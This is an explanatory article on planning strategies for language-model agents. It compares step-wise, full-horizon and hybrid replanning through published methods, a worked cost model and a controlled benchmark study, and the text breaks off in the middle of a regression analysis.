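# Combining Full-Horizon and Step-Wise Planning in Language-Model Agents

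## Step-wise planning, full-horizon planning and ways to combine them

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by choosing actions and responding to their results. Planning means deciding which actions to take and in what order. In step-wise planning, the model chooses one action, sees the result, and then chooses the next. In full-horizon planning, it writes the complete sequence of actions before any of them runs. Hybrid planning falls between the two, with the model planning several steps or the whole task ahead and revising or extending that plan during execution. The best-known purely step-wise and purely full-horizon methods date from 2022 and 2023, and most direct comparisons between them and the hybrids appeared in 2025 and 2026.

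### Agents, tool calls and plans

A language model takes in text and produces text. To act on anything else, it needs surrounding software, called the harness in *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks. The model's output can include a request to an outside program, such as a web search or a database query. This request is a tool call, and the harness carries it out. The reply, whether a search result, a database record or an error message, is the observation, and the harness adds it to the model's next input. One run of the model on one input is a model call. Commercial models keep no memory between calls, so the harness resends the accumulated history each time.

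*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) uses "plan" only for a sequence of tool calls specific enough to run. The executor, which may be plain code or a further model call for each step, runs the plan. An agent's planning horizon is the number of steps it plans before executing any. This differs from a task's horizon, which the survey by Chen and colleagues defines as the number of sequential actions the task requires. For example, an agent that plans one action at a time has a planning horizon of one, even if the task requires fifty actions.

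### A question that takes four tool calls

Otani and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a question: "Which company has more employees, Google or the parent company of Instagram?" Their agent answers from a knowledge base, a database of entities and the relations between them, through tools that look up an entity, follow a relation from one entity to another, or compare two entities on some attribute. The question takes four calls:

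```
a1  look up Google -----------------------------------+


|


+--> a4  compare employees


|
a2  look up Instagram --> a3  follow "parent company" +
```

The arrows mark dependencies. Call a3 needs the output of a2, and a4 needs the outputs of a1 and a3. Calls a1 and a2 can run in either order or at the same time. The depth of the graph is the length of its longest chain of dependent calls. Here that chain is a2, a3, a4, so the depth is 3. The breadth is the number of calls divided by the depth, and it measures how much of the work could run in parallel. Here it is 4/3.

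The model can write all four calls without knowing that Instagram's parent company is Meta. The planning prompt lets it use a placeholder for the output of an earlier step, so a3 reads "follow the parent-company relation from whatever a2 returned", and the executor fills in the value when it arrives. Full-horizon planning of tool calls depends on these placeholders, which work when the missing facts are values to fill in within a known sequence of steps but fail when those facts determine which steps the task needs.

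### The two pure strategies in notation

Write q for the user's question, aᵢ for the i-th action and oᵢ for the observation that follows it. Otani and colleagues write π for the agent's policy, which is in practice the model together with its prompt. A step-wise agent draws its action at step t from the question and everything that has happened so far:

aₜ ∼ π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

The symbol ∼ means "drawn from", since a model's output is partly random. A full-horizon agent draws a whole plan P, a sequence of T actions, from the question alone:

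P ∼ π(q)

The executor then works through P without consulting the model. If the agent replans after step k, it draws a new plan P′ for the rest of the task:

P′ ∼ π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ)

After step k, a step-wise agent and a full-horizon agent that replans would both work from the same question, actions and observations. The step-wise agent would write only the next action, while the full-horizon agent would write a plan for all the remaining steps.

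Under eager monitoring, the model reads every result before the next action, as a step-wise agent always does. Under lazy monitoring, the harness calls the model only when a trigger (an event or rule that causes replanning) fires. Otani and colleagues used a simple and common trigger, a tool call that returns an error or no valid result. They reasoned that with a suitable trigger, a full-horizon agent should match a step-wise agent while calling the model less often, and their experiments largely supported this for well-defined data lookups. They also suspect that full-horizon planning has a reputation for brittleness partly because earlier studies tested it without replanning.

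The argument depends on how good the trigger is. Suppose the lookup in a1 returned a record for Google the search engine instead of Google the company. The call would have succeeded, so a trigger that detects only failures would not fire, and the executor would go on to compare the wrong record. A step-wise agent would at least have the record in its context when choosing its next action.

### Counting model calls

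On the Google and Instagram question, a step-wise agent that issues one action per call needs four model calls. Some step-wise agents can issue independent actions together, so they would request a1 and a2 at once and finish in three rounds, the depth of the graph. A full-horizon agent needs one call.

If the plan looks up the relation "parent company" but the database stores that link under "owned by", a3 returns nothing. Without replanning, the run ends there because a4 has nothing to compare. With replanning, the harness gives the model the completed steps and their results, and the model writes a continuation. In the replanning prompt of Otani and colleagues, the continuation may add steps but may not repeat or alter completed ones, so the results of a1 and a2 carry over. The new plan contains a corrected third step and the comparison, bringing the total to two model calls. The step-wise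 agent also needs one more call than before, to try the relation under another name.

| Strategy | Model calls if nothing fails | Model calls if one lookup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Step-wise, one action per call | 4 | 5 |
| Step-wise, independent actions together | 3 | 4 |
| Full-horizon without replanning | 1 | 1, with no answer |
| Full-horizon with replanning on failure | 1 | 2 |

These counts treat the output of a4 as the answer. An agent that makes a final model call to read the results and write a reply needs one more call in every row that reaches an answer. If one further attempt fixes each failure, a plan of T steps with f failures takes T + f calls step-wise and 1 + f calls with replanning on failure, so replanning saves T − 1 calls however many failures occur. But a replanning call usually generates more text than a step-wise call, because it writes out all the remaining steps instead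 of a single action.

### The pure forms in the literature

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave step-wise planning its standard form. The model repeatedly writes a "thought", a passage of reasoning that has no effect on the outside world, then writes an action and receives an observation. For question answering they supplied three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string within it, and finish with an answer. Because finishing is a separate action, ReAct would need a fifth model call on the Google and Instagram question. A thought may contain a plan for the whole task, but the model still chooses each action afresh and need not follow what it wrote earlier. The reason the method worked is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced its gains to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the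 test task, and found no benefit from interleaving thoughts with actions.

Full-horizon planning can be applied to reasoning without tools. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaced "Let's think step by step" with an instruction to devise a plan and then carry it out, all within a single reply. The change was meant to stop the model from skipping necessary reasoning steps, and it raised GPT-3's average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic problems from 70.4% to 72.9%. Because the method uses no tools, it produces no observations and doesn't address when an agent should look at a result.

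*ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), short for "reasoning without observation", brought full-horizon planning to tool use. A Planner writes every step in advance, using placeholders for results that do not exist yet, and never revises the plan. Workers then make the tool calls, and a Solver reads the plan and all the evidence and writes the answer. The Planner and the Solver take one model call each, regardless of the number of steps, but any tools that are themselves language models add further calls.

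ReWOO reduces the amount of text sent to the model by more than it reduces the number of calls. In a ReAct run of k steps, the harness sends the instructions, examples and question k times. It also resends the record of the first step k − 1 times, of the second k − 2 times, and so on, for a total of k(k − 1)/2 repetitions. In ReWOO, each step's plan and evidence enter the Solver's input once. For the four-step question, ReAct resends 6 step records and ReWOO sends 4; for a twenty-step task, the numbers are 190 and 20.

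Xu and colleagues compared ReWOO with ReAct, running both on GPT-3.5. They used 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. ReWOO used 1,986 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per question, and ReAct used 9,795. Accuracy was 42.4% for ReWOO and 40.8% for ReAct, a gap too small to mean much at that sample size. Average accuracy over six public benchmarks was 60.9% for ReWOO and 58.3% for ReAct.

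How each method failed is more relevant to combining them. The researchers labelled 100 failed HotpotQA runs of each, allowing more than one label per run. Faulty reasoning appeared in 76 of the ReAct failures and 51 of the ReWOO failures. Eighteen ReAct runs and no ReWOO runs hit the model's limit of 4,096 tokens, often after the agent had alternated between tools in a loop. That limit dates from 2023, and current models accept far longer inputs. ReWOO's characteristic mistake was to make a sensible plan based on a wrong expectation of what a tool would return. For example, it would plan to search for a person's Wikipedia page and extract the person's age from the result, but the result contained no age. ReWOO also drew the wrong conclusion from sound evidence more often than ReAct, in 11 cases compared with 3.

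### When the agent cannot see what it needs

Partial observability is the clearest obstacle to planning everything in advance. The agent cannot see some of the facts a complete plan requires and learns them only by acting. Xu and colleagues give an example from ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The agent stands in a room with 27 pieces of furniture and fixtures, including twelve shelves, five drawers and a safe, and must put a vase in the safe without knowing where to find one. A full-horizon planner has to write out a search of every possible place, so its plan is as long as the longest possible step-wise search, whereas a step-wise agent stops looking as soon as it finds a vase. A placeholder for the vase's location doesn't help, because the next steps depend on where the vase is.

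*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes such tasks as a series of planning rounds. In each round, the model receives the task and the history so far and writes a plan segment. The harness runs the segment until it ends or the environment rejects an action, and then the next round begins. The commitment length is the number of planned actions that run before the model plans again. It is 1 for a step-wise agent and, if no action is rejected, the length of the entire plan for a full-horizon agent.

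How far ahead an agent can plan depends on what it is willing to assume. In one of the test environments used by Huang and colleagues, the agent knows where a coin is but can't see how the rooms connect. What they call a conservative agent relies only on facts it has read or observed, so it plans as far as an intermediate goal, such as entering an unexplored room, and extends the plan from there. An aggressive agent guesses whatever it doesn't know, plans all the way to the coin and replans when it walks into a wall. Conservative planning need not be step-wise. An agent that has mapped five rooms can plan a route through all five at once, using only what it has seen.

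Chen and colleagues concluded from their survey that where a system falls between planning everything first and planning one step at a time is more closely related to the uncertainty of its environment than to the sophistication of its model. They added that there was still no clean test of this as of July 2026.

### Where the mixing happens

"Hybrid planning" can also refer to a different idea, pairing a language model with another system. That system may be a symbolic planner, as in LLM+P, or a learned model that predicts the results of actions, as *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) proposes. Hybrids of step-wise and full-horizon planning fall into five kinds, depending on where they combine the two strategies.

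The simplest way to combine them is to replan on a trigger, as in the failed lookup above. The trigger can be a failed tool call, a rejected move or the model's own judgement. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's judgement. At every step the model can write a new plan followed by an action, or keep the old plan and write only an action. It is trained with rewards for progress on the task and a penalty for each token spent on planning, so that it learns when a new plan helps enough to justify the extra tokens. Although the model plans only occasionally, monitoring is eager throughout, because the model reads every observation and chooses every action itself.

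A second kind replans after every k steps, whether or not anything has gone wrong. This guards against plan drift, the loss of a plan's usefulness as the situation departs from what the plan assumed. Drift may not produce an error message, so a schedule can catch it where a failure trigger would not. Paglieri and colleagues tested several intervals. At k = 1 the agent plans before every action, which they equate with ReAct. With k = 2 on the Google and Instagram question, an agent of their type would plan, look up both companies, plan again, and then follow the relation and compare. It would make two plans but four model calls, because each action needs its own call. A harness that ran two actions after each call, without consulting the model in between, would need only two calls. Papers describe both arrangements as planning every k steps, but only the second saves calls.

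Other systems switch modes within a task. In an early example from the ReAct paper, Yao and colleagues used a fallback when ReAct had produced no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA. The fallback uses no tools; the model reasons through the question 21 times and gives the most common answer. The combination reached 35.1% accuracy, compared with 27.4% for ReAct alone and 33.4% for the fallback alone. The gain over the fallback is small, and the combination also had the benefit of both methods' attempts. More recent systems switch specifically between full-horizon and step-wise planning. Otani and colleagues cite ADaPT and ReAcTree, which start from a global plan and turn to step-wise planning when execution fails or part of the task proves too complex. In the running example, such an agent would write all four calls, discover that the relation was missing, and then explore Instagram's database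 entry one query at a time until it found the link to Meta.

A system can also choose a mode once per task, before it begins, as Select-Then-Decompose (2025) does. A good selector would send the company question to a full-horizon planner and the vase task to a step-wise one. Each run then uses a single strategy throughout, so the system combines the two only across tasks. Any gain must come from telling the tasks apart before the system has made any observations.

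The fifth kind splits planning into two levels. A planner writes a short list of goals in ordinary language, and an executor, also a language model, works out the tool calls for each goal one at a time. For the company question, the plan might have two lines, "find Instagram's parent company" and "compare its number of employees with Google's", and the executor would have to find the database's name for each relation. Plan-and-Act, a 2025 system for navigating websites, trains its planner and executor separately. The controlled study by Otani and colleagues deliberately omits the upper level and compares strategies only for choosing individual tool calls. A finding that step-wise tool calls have no advantage in database lookups therefore doesn't show whether a written list of goals would help an agent that works step by step.

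One system can belong to several of these kinds. Plan-and-Act, for example, also repairs its high-level plan when execution departs from it, so Huang and colleagues use it as their model of an aggressive planner. These designs all require a decision about when to change course. Otani and colleagues found that developers still make this decision largely by rule of thumb, with little systematic evidence on which cues should trigger a switch.

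## Theoretical reasons to expect a mixture to do better

Researchers have tried to work out what an agent loses by looking only one action ahead, what resources it uses to make each new plan, and what it misses by not reading every result. Their arguments all support planning beyond the next action, but they differ on how often the agent should replan, and each depends on conditions that many real tasks do not meet.

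### The myopic trap

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, proved that taking the best-looking action at each step can be arbitrarily worse than following the best plan. Their setting removes every difficulty from outside the agent. The agent always knows its current state, each action leads to exactly one known next state, and the agent can evaluate a move before making it. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards. In state s, a step-wise greedy agent assigns a score û(s, a) to each available action a and takes the one with the highest score. The proof does not assume that the score reflects anything beyond the current step.

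Even with only two actions to choose from, a greedy agent can do arbitrarily worse than the best plan. Suppose an agent at a fork scores the left path 0.9 and the right path 0.6. Neither first move earns a reward. The left path ends in an empty room, and the right path leads to a room where the next move earns a reward of M. The greedy agent goes left and gets 0, while the best plan gets M, which can be any positive number. Wang and colleagues call an action like the left turn a myopic trap. A database question about the birthplace of a company's founder could contain one. From the company's entry, the link "headquarters location" looks closest to a question about a place, but only the link "founder" leads to the answer.

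Beam search is a common way to make step-by-step choice less short-sighted. It keeps the B partial plans with the highest total scores and extends each of them. The second theorem shows that beam search can still fail, however large B is. Suppose the agent has B + 1 useless first actions with a score of 1 and one good first action with a score of 0. The useless actions fill all B places, so the search drops the good one before any reward appears.

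Simulating each candidate action and the move after it is enough to escape the trap at the fork, because the agent then sees M. But a reward can also lie just beyond the point where the simulation stops. For an agent that adds up the rewards of the next k moves in a task of H moves, Wang and colleagues constructed environments in which the shortfall is at least

R_max × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where R_max is the largest reward for a single move and the brackets mean rounding down. In a 21-move task, an agent that looks at four moves can miss four such rewards, and an agent that looks at nine can miss two.

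These worst-case results concern environments built to defeat a given score, so they do not measure how often traps occur. They also assume a short-sighted score. If û(s, a) equalled the total future reward of taking action a and acting well afterwards, the greedy agent would be optimal. A language model's preference for its next action may contain some of this foresight, either from training or because the model has just sketched a plan in a ReAct-style thought. Wang and colleagues classify ReAct and ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning as greedy, but this is a modelling assumption that the theorems do not establish. Writing out a full plan does not necessarily avoid the trap either, because a model that writes from start to finish commits to the first action before it has written the consequences. It avoids the trap only if those consequences can change the first choice.

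To measure how often agents fall into traps, the researchers used questions that an agent answers by moving from entity to entity through a database. They supplied a part of the database guaranteed to contain a path to the answer. An action counted as a trap if it ranked near the top on the local score but led somewhere much worse than an alternative, such as a region from which the agent could no longer reach the answer. The greedy agent chose a trap as its first action 55.6% of the time, compared with 71.9% for beam search and 23.6% for an agent that simulated two moves. After a wrong first move, the greedy agent reached the answer in only 5.4% of cases. The strategies performed equally well when the researchers forced a correct first action, but all of them failed when the researchers forced a trap, partly because some traps, by definition, cut off the answer.

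### FLARE and receding-horizon control

Wang and colleagues conclude that to plan coherently over the long term, an agent must evaluate possible futures explicitly, use what it learns to reassess earlier choices, and limit how much of a plan it commits to. Their method, FLARE (Future-aware Lookahead with Reward Estimation), does this with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures through repeated simulation.

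Before each real action, the language model proposes up to eight candidates, and FLARE runs 16 simulations of up to three moves each. Within a simulation it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + 1.4 √(log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1))

Here Q(s, a) is the average score of earlier simulations that took action a in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, a) is the number of times simulations have tried a in s. The square root is larger for actions with few trials, which keeps the search from settling too early on one branch. A language model scores each simulated sequence as a whole by comparing it with others, and FLARE reuses an old score when a new sequence is nearly the same. Each score then counts toward the average for every action in the sequence, so a first action that looks good at first but keeps leading to poor endings loses value. The agent carries out the best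 first action, discards the rest of the plan and searches again from the new state.

The main tests covered three sets of database questions, four language models and two existing agent frameworks. On ComplexWebQuestions, average accuracy was 59.8% with greedy choice, 66.5% with two-move simulation and 71.8% with FLARE. Gains on the other two sets were similar, and on all three, two-move simulation alone gave about half of FLARE's gain. FLARE with a small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, beat greedy choice with GPT-4o in five of six comparisons and came within 0.1 points in the other. With the small model, FLARE used about 21,000 tokens per question.

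These question sets satisfy the theorem's assumptions by design. The researchers also tried 200 tasks from ALFWorld, a text game of household chores that does not fully satisfy them. With GPT-4o-mini, ReAct succeeded in 61.3% of tasks, ReAct with FLARE in 77.8%, and a tree search that committed to its whole plan in 73.5%. FLARE's 4.3-point lead over that search is about nine tasks, which is weak evidence for limited commitment. A model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting reached 77.4% without any tree search, effectively the same as FLARE, so it seems possible to train much of the needed foresight into a step-wise agent.

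FLARE also needs to simulate the future. The simulation is exact in a database whose links are all known, but an agent on an unfamiliar website often cannot know what a button does before pressing it, and some actions, such as sending a message, cannot be undone. Wang and colleagues argue that the method extends to many settings with hidden facts, because it only requires that the agent can simulate and evaluate possible futures. However, the theorems cover only deterministic, fully structured environments. In other environments, the agent may have to simulate the future using a language model's guesses, and it relies on more of them the further ahead it looks.

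Planning far ahead and acting on only the start of the plan comes from control engineering. Mattingley, Wang and Boyd (2011), in *Receding Horizon Control*, describe a controller that repeatedly solves an optimisation problem over a moving time window, using predictions of future costs, disturbances and limits. In the standard form, it applies only the first control action, takes new measurements and solves the problem again. The method's main disadvantage, according to their earlier paper, *Code Generation for Receding Horizon Control*, is that it must solve a problem at every step, which led many engineers to think it suitable only for slow systems. Mattingley and colleagues also note that, for some problems, a skilled designer can achieve similar performance by tuning a conventional controller.

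FLARE also uses a lot of computation. It plans several moves ahead but carries out only one before planning again, and it runs 16 simulations for each action. The theorem therefore supports looking ahead, but gives no reason to read results less often or make fewer model calls.

### Planning as a purchase

Paglieri and colleagues start from the expense. In their framework, a new plan is something the agent buys, and it should buy one only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. They call the benefit the planning advantage:

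A_plan(cₜ) = E[V(cₜ, pₜ) − V(cₜ, pₜ₋₁)]

Here cₜ is the agent's context at step t, pₜ₋₁ is its existing plan and pₜ is a new one. V is the reward the agent can expect from then on if it follows the given plan, and E is the average over the new plans the model might write. For example, suppose the existing plan would earn 6 more points and the model is equally likely to write a new plan worth 8, 8 or 5. The new plans average 7, so the planning advantage is 1 point, even though the new plan would be worse than the existing one a third of the time.

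The cost has three parts. The token cost is proportional to the length of the plan. The latency cost is the harm done by the time spent planning, which matters for a robot but is zero in the turn-based games that Paglieri and colleagues used. The instability cost is the harm from changing course too often. An agent walking east to collect iron might replan and turn west for food, then replan again and turn back, having achieved neither. They write this cost as

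C_noise = k_noise · f_p · (1 − Q̄_p)

where f_p is how often the agent plans, Q̄_p is the average quality of its plans and k_noise is a constant. Frequent planning does most harm when the plans are poor.

The planning advantage is close to zero immediately after planning, because a second plan would draw on the same information as the first and would probably be no better. It grows as the agent acts, because plan drift sets in and the agent observes things the old plan did not take into account. A surprise can increase it in a single step, as when an opponent's unexpected move makes the existing plan useless. The framework thus gives a reason to replan on a schedule, because drift builds up with time, and also to replan when triggered by a surprise, which can happen between scheduled replans.

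How quickly a plan goes out of date depends on how detailed it is, how accurate the model that wrote it is, and how quickly the environment changes. In chess, "control the centre" remains useful for many moves but gives little guidance on the next one. A specific sequence of moves tells the player exactly what to do but may be out of date after the opponent's reply. This is an argument for two levels of planning, in which a broad plan can stay in place while a second component works out the details as it goes.

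In this framework, planning at every step is right only if the advantage exceeds the cost after every action, and never replanning is right only if it never does. Most long tasks probably fall somewhere in between, and intermediate planning frequencies did best in most of the settings that Paglieri and colleagues tested.

The framework does not predict the best replanning frequency, because nobody knows V in advance. The agent does not calculate it either, although it is trained to approximate the right trade-off in its decisions. The terms also partly overlap, since a poor new plan both lowers the planning advantage and raises the instability cost. It is also unclear whether better models should replan more or less often. Their plans are better, so frequent replanning does less harm, but those plans also last longer, so they need replacing less often.

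### The same information at different times

Otani and colleagues argue that an agent can often perform nearly as well when it replans only rarely. When a full-horizon agent replans, it uses the same history as a step-wise agent, only later, so an agent with a good trigger for replanning should lose little performance.

The two agents have equal information only if they have taken the same steps. If a step-wise agent would have changed course at step 3 and the trigger fires at step 8, the full-horizon agent has already taken five steps that the step-wise agent would not have taken. It has lost little if those steps used few resources and can be undone. If one of them deleted a file or booked a flight, a new plan may not be able to repair the damage.

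To explain their results, Otani and colleagues also conjecture that replanning less often could itself be an advantage. Step-wise agents sometimes repeat a failed call with identical arguments. An agent that replans only after failures has fewer occasions for such short-sighted retries. When it does replan, it must plan all the way to the goal, which may push it to change its approach.

The main weakness of the argument is that silent errors, such as a lookup that mistakenly returns the record for Google the search engine, never set off a failure trigger. The trigger also doesn't stop a plan that succeeds early. If the second step of a ten-step plan finds the final answer, the executor still runs the remaining eight steps because nothing has failed.

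A step-wise agent can notice a wrong value, but often doesn't. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, inserted faults into the tools of agents working one call at a time on 24 multi-step tasks. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout or a message that the tool was unavailable. Others changed a result without changing its format, for example by moving a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked correctly, so some of the detections were probably false alarms.

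The six models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may notice more. Telling the agent to check each result made no difference in the two models Kraishan tested this on. But an earlier paper, *Tools Fail* (2024), found that warnings and other additions to the prompt could teach models to doubt a broken calculator. Kraishan points out that the models in that study had to judge a single output on request, whereas an agent in the middle of a task must spot the anomaly while also following a plan.

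A failure trigger catches none of these silent errors, and step-wise reading catches only some of them. Eager monitoring therefore helps here, but less than its name suggests. Noticing an error also doesn't ensure recovery. Kraishan found that, for a given kind of fault, agents that noticed it were more likely to finish in the same state as a fault-free run, but the association weakened after accounting for differences between models.

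### How long to follow a plan

A small calculation shows how these considerations combine. It is an illustration and not a published finding. Suppose an agent replans every k steps and each replan costs c. Each step has a small probability p of making the rest of the plan useless, and each step the agent then takes before its next replan wastes w. If the plan fails at step i, the agent wastes the remaining k − i steps. Adding these up over all values of i gives k(k − 1)/2, so the expected waste in one stretch of k steps is about pwk(k − 1)/2. Dividing the cost of the replan and the expected waste by k gives

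cost per step ≈ c/k + pw(k − 1)/2

A longer interval spreads the cost of planning over more steps but increases the waste. The total is lowest where the derivative, −c/k² + pw/2, is zero, which gives

k ≈ √(2c/(pw))

Suppose c = 2 and w = 1, so that a replan counts as much as two wasted steps. The best interval between replans is then 20 steps if p is 0.01 and 10 steps if p is 0.04.

| When the agent replans | Cost per step, p = 0.01 | Cost per step, p = 0.04 |
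|---|---|---|
| Every step | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Every 5 steps | 0.420 | 0.480 |
| Every 10 steps | 0.245 | 0.380 |
| Every 20 steps | 0.195 | 0.480 |
| Every 40 steps | 0.245 | 0.830 |
| As soon as the plan fails | 0.020 | 0.080 |

Because of the square root, a fourfold increase in the failure rate only halves the best interval. The interval also doesn't need to be exact. When p is 0.01, replanning twice or half as often as is ideal raises the overhead by about a quarter.

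Computer engineers have long used a formula of the same form to decide how often a long-running program should save its work. As *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) recounts, Young showed in 1974 that the best interval between saves is √(2T_f T_s), where T_f is the average time between failures and T_s is the time needed to save. Saving corresponds to replanning, and T_f to 1/p. However, a crashed program loses the work done between its last save and the crash, while an agent with a failed plan wastes the steps it takes after the failure until it replans.

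Both pure strategies are limiting cases of the model. If the best interval is longer than the task, as in a 12-step task with p at 0.01, the agent should plan once and not replan on a schedule. Replanning at every step is better than replanning at every second step only when pw, the expected waste from one more step, is greater than c, the effort of making a plan. The instability described by Paglieri and colleagues would increase c. If c rose from 2 to 4.5, the best interval at p = 0.01 would grow from 20 steps to 30. Mistakes that are harder to undo shorten the interval, and raising w from 1 to 25 would reduce it from 20 steps to 4.

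The model is heavily simplified. It assumes that every plan takes the same amount of text, although choosing one action takes less than planning forty, so the 2.000 in the table makes an ordinary step-wise agent look worse than it is. It also keeps p constant, although detailed plans drift faster than broad ones.

The last row of the table describes an ideal trigger that detects every failure immediately and costs nothing to run. The cost per step is then only pc, about a tenth of the best schedule's cost at p = 0.01. A real trigger may need to examine every result. If each check costs m, the total is m + pc per step, and at p = 0.01 this is less than the schedule's cost only if m is below 0.175, about 9% of the cost of a replan. Looking for an error code easily meets that limit, but having a large model read the whole history may not.

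Silent errors are a reason to combine a trigger with a schedule. Suppose that p is 0.04 and that three-quarters of failures produce an error message. The trigger handles those with an overhead of 0.06 per step. Silent failures occur at a rate of 0.01 per step, for which the best schedule is again every 20 steps, with an overhead of 0.195. The combined overhead is about 0.255 per step, compared with 0.380 for the best schedule alone. With the trigger alone, a silent error would keep wasting steps until a later failure produced an error message or the task ended.

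## Controlled comparison of replanning on failure with planning at every step

In May 2026, Otani and colleagues presented the most direct test of whether an agent needs to read every result before acting again. They ran two agents with the same models and tools on the same questions. One planned a single step at a time. The other, which they call full-horizon, wrote a complete plan and replanned whenever a tool call failed, which makes it a hybrid. The hybrid was about as accurate as the step-wise agent and needed much less input text.

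Every agent in the study that carried out a plan could also replan, so the results can't show what replanning adds to a fixed plan. Measuring that would require extra versions of the agent. *ReHoPER* (2026) tested such versions of its method for multi-step questions, one without replanning and one without looking ahead.

### Questions, tools and prompts

Four of the five question sets require the agent to query a database. For KQA Pro, which covers part of Wikidata, the agent has 27 tools. GrailQA, WebQSP and GraphQ cover Freebase and share seven tools. The fifth set joins up to five separate HotpotQA questions into one task, with 200 tasks for each number of questions. Its agents have a search tool and a tool for comparisons and simple reasoning. The search tool is itself a language model, which answers a question using ten retrieved Wikipedia passages.

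Both agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Gemini-3-Flash, and attempted every question three times. They received the same tool definitions and the same ten worked examples, chosen for their similarity to the question. Their initial instructions differed only in whether they asked for "the entire plan" or "one action at a time". Both had the same limits of 30 tool calls and eight retries after failures.

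Both errors and empty results triggered replanning. An empty result can be correct, for example when a database lists no children for a person, so the replanning prompt allowed the model to continue with its original plan if it judged the result valid.

### Accuracy

The hybrid was more accurate in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and the step-wise agent in the other nine. In 15 of the 20, their accuracy differed by less than three percentage points. The table gives each agent's percentage of correct answers, with the hybrid's first.

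| Question set | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 80.4 / 80.6 | 90.1 / 91.2 | 83.4 / 84.8 | 90.8 / 87.0 |
| GrailQA | 72.5 / 72.6 | 80.4 / 78.2 | 72.2 / 74.0 | 84.5 / 69.1 |
| WebQSP | 75.1 / 72.9 | 77.1 / 75.9 | 78.0 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 79.9 |
| GraphQ | 53.5 / 54.0 | 70.4 / 70.2 | 62.0 / 59.4 | 74.9 / 57.7 |
| HotpotQA, joined | 57.2 / 60.4 | 60.5 / 59.3 | 51.7 / 61.5 | 54.5 / 51.9 |

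The hybrid leads by 1.6 points on average over all 20 combinations, entirely because of Gemini-3-Flash. Gemini did better as a hybrid on every dataset, including by 15.4 points on GrailQA and 17.2 on GraphQ. Without Gemini, the step-wise agent leads by 0.6 points on average and wins nine of the remaining 15 combinations. That lead depends on one result on HotpotQA, where Qwen scored 9.8 points higher with step-wise planning. In the other 14 combinations, the average difference is about a tenth of a point.

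These numbers support the paper's own conclusion that the two strategies are roughly equal on such tasks, but not the claim in the summary on the conference's page for Otani and colleagues that full-horizon planning "consistently yields higher accuracy".

Like Qwen, GPT-4.1-mini did better on HotpotQA when planning at every step, by 3.2 points, while GPT-5-mini and Gemini, the two that the paper classes as reasoning models, did slightly worse. This may be because a model that doesn't reason at length before answering struggles to plan searches for five unrelated questions at once, but the study did not test this.

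### Tokens and cost

The step-wise agent used between 1.3 and 4.7 times as many input tokens as the hybrid. The abstract gives a figure of two to three times, which Chen and colleagues repeat in their survey. That fairly describes the middle of the range, but only four of the 20 combinations fall between two and three. The difference depends largely on the tools, because a step-wise agent resends all their definitions at every step. On KQA Pro, which has 27 complicated tools, the step-wise agent used 2.7 to 4.7 times as many input tokens as the hybrid, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 times as many on HotpotQA, which has two simple tools.

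The hybrid wrote more output tokens than the step-wise agent in 15 of the 20 combinations, because it writes out all the remaining steps again each time it replans. The paper states that the hybrid saves output tokens for the two reasoning models, but its results support this only for GPT-5-mini, which wrote 1,725 tokens per KQA Pro question as a hybrid and 3,577 as a step-wise agent. Gemini wrote more as a hybrid on all five sets, including 1,844 tokens against 622 on HotpotQA. Gemini's totals look low for a model set to reason at medium effort, so they may leave out its hidden reasoning. If so, they don't show which strategy produced less output overall.

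Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, so the extra output reduces the saving. At the prices in Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, the published counts for Gemini imply these costs per 1,000 questions:

| Question set | Hybrid | Step-wise |
|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | $9.83 | $39.95 |
| HotpotQA, joined | $20.21 | $30.43 |

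The hybrid is still cheaper, but on HotpotQA the ratio falls from 1.9 for input tokens to 1.5 for cost. Many providers discount repeated input, which would probably narrow the gap further because much of a step-wise agent's input repeats text it has already sent.

The comparison also uses the form of step-wise planning that requires the most model calls, with only one action per call. This matters most on the joined HotpotQA tasks, where many of the searches are independent.

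The saving also requires an executor that can run several steps without calling the model. *The Default Trap* (2026) tested a language model that received a plan but still worked through the task itself. On airline tasks with a Gemini model, the executor used 90,700 tokens per task without a plan and 133,800 or 138,500 with one, depending on the plan. Adding a plan to a step-wise agent can therefore raise its token use by about half.

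### Does step-wise planning help more on harder questions?

Otani and colleagues measured difficulty using the graph of tool calls in a reference solution, specifically its depth (the longest chain of dependent calls) and breadth (how much of the work could run in parallel). A step-wise agent might gain an advantage as either increases, because a longer or wider plan has more places to go wrong.

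They tested this with a logistic regression, which relates the probability p of a correct answer to several factors at once:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d + β₂b + β₃s + β₄ds + β₅bs + controls

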